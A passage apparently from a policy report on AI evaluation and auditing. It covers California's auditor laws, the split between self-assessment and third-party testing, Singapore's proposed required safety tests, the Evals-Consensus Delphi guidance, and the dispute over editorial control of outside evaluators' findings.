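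California relies more on incentives. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws don't require AI companies to get an audit, but getting one can help reduce their legal liability for harm. From 2029, auditors will have to register with the state before doing this work, although the governor has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

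The audits covered by these laws assess the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. For example, an auditor might check whether a company followed its published safety framework without measuring the model's hacking ability. The laws could therefore create a lot of work for auditors but do little for people who write evaluations. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

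A narrower California law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These auditors may need ways to test how a chatbot responds to a distressed or vulnerable child. Mental health benchmarks may be in more demand among them than among companies that are mainly worried about weapons.

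Most rules elsewhere let companies assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation in laws, bills and policies. Self-assessment appears in 90 of them (66%), while 30 (22%) allow for an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. Another 23 set up bodies or programmes, such as safety institutes and testing toolkits, without requiring any evaluation.

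Singapore's framework proposes a baseline set of required safety tests. This would create the most direct demand for particular evaluations, because companies would have to run the listed tests even if their staff thought the scores were useless. The choice of tests would also matter much more, because a saturated or faulty test could stay in use for years if officials were slow to revise the list.

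### What evaluators have agreed on

Companies might find outside tests more useful if people agreed on how to write and report them. The Evals-Consensus project has tried to reach such an agreement through a Delphi study, in which experts typically rate a list of proposals separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then rate the proposals again. Senior or outspoken members have less influence over the rest because the experts don't have to argue in the same room.

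Reuel and colleagues describe how researchers can prepare the proposals for such a study. They searched published papers for descriptions of common problems and for statements that recommend or warn against particular ways of designing, running, reporting or following up evaluations. They then grouped similar statements for experts to judge later.

Evals-Consensus invited people from government, universities, industry and evaluation organisations to take part. It published its first guidance in 2026 after a public consultation, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and people and organisations from several sectors signed a statement of support. The digest doesn't mention any disagreement between companies and auditors. A Delphi study is designed to find common ground,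 so its final recommendations may barely cover proposals that still divided the groups.

The two groups disagree publicly about who controls an outside evaluator's findings. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, while OpenAI's contracts require evaluators to get the company's approval before publishing. Even if both groups followed the same advice on documentation, they might still disagree about who controls the findings.

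Guidance on maintenance also won't help much if authors don't know whether anyone uses their tests. Li and colleagues suggest that an organisation such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already works with companies and academics, could collect this information and pass it on. A company might tell a government body in confidence that it runs GridBreak every month, even if it wouldn't say so in a system card. The authors would then have a reason to keep the test working and could ask what would make the score more useful.
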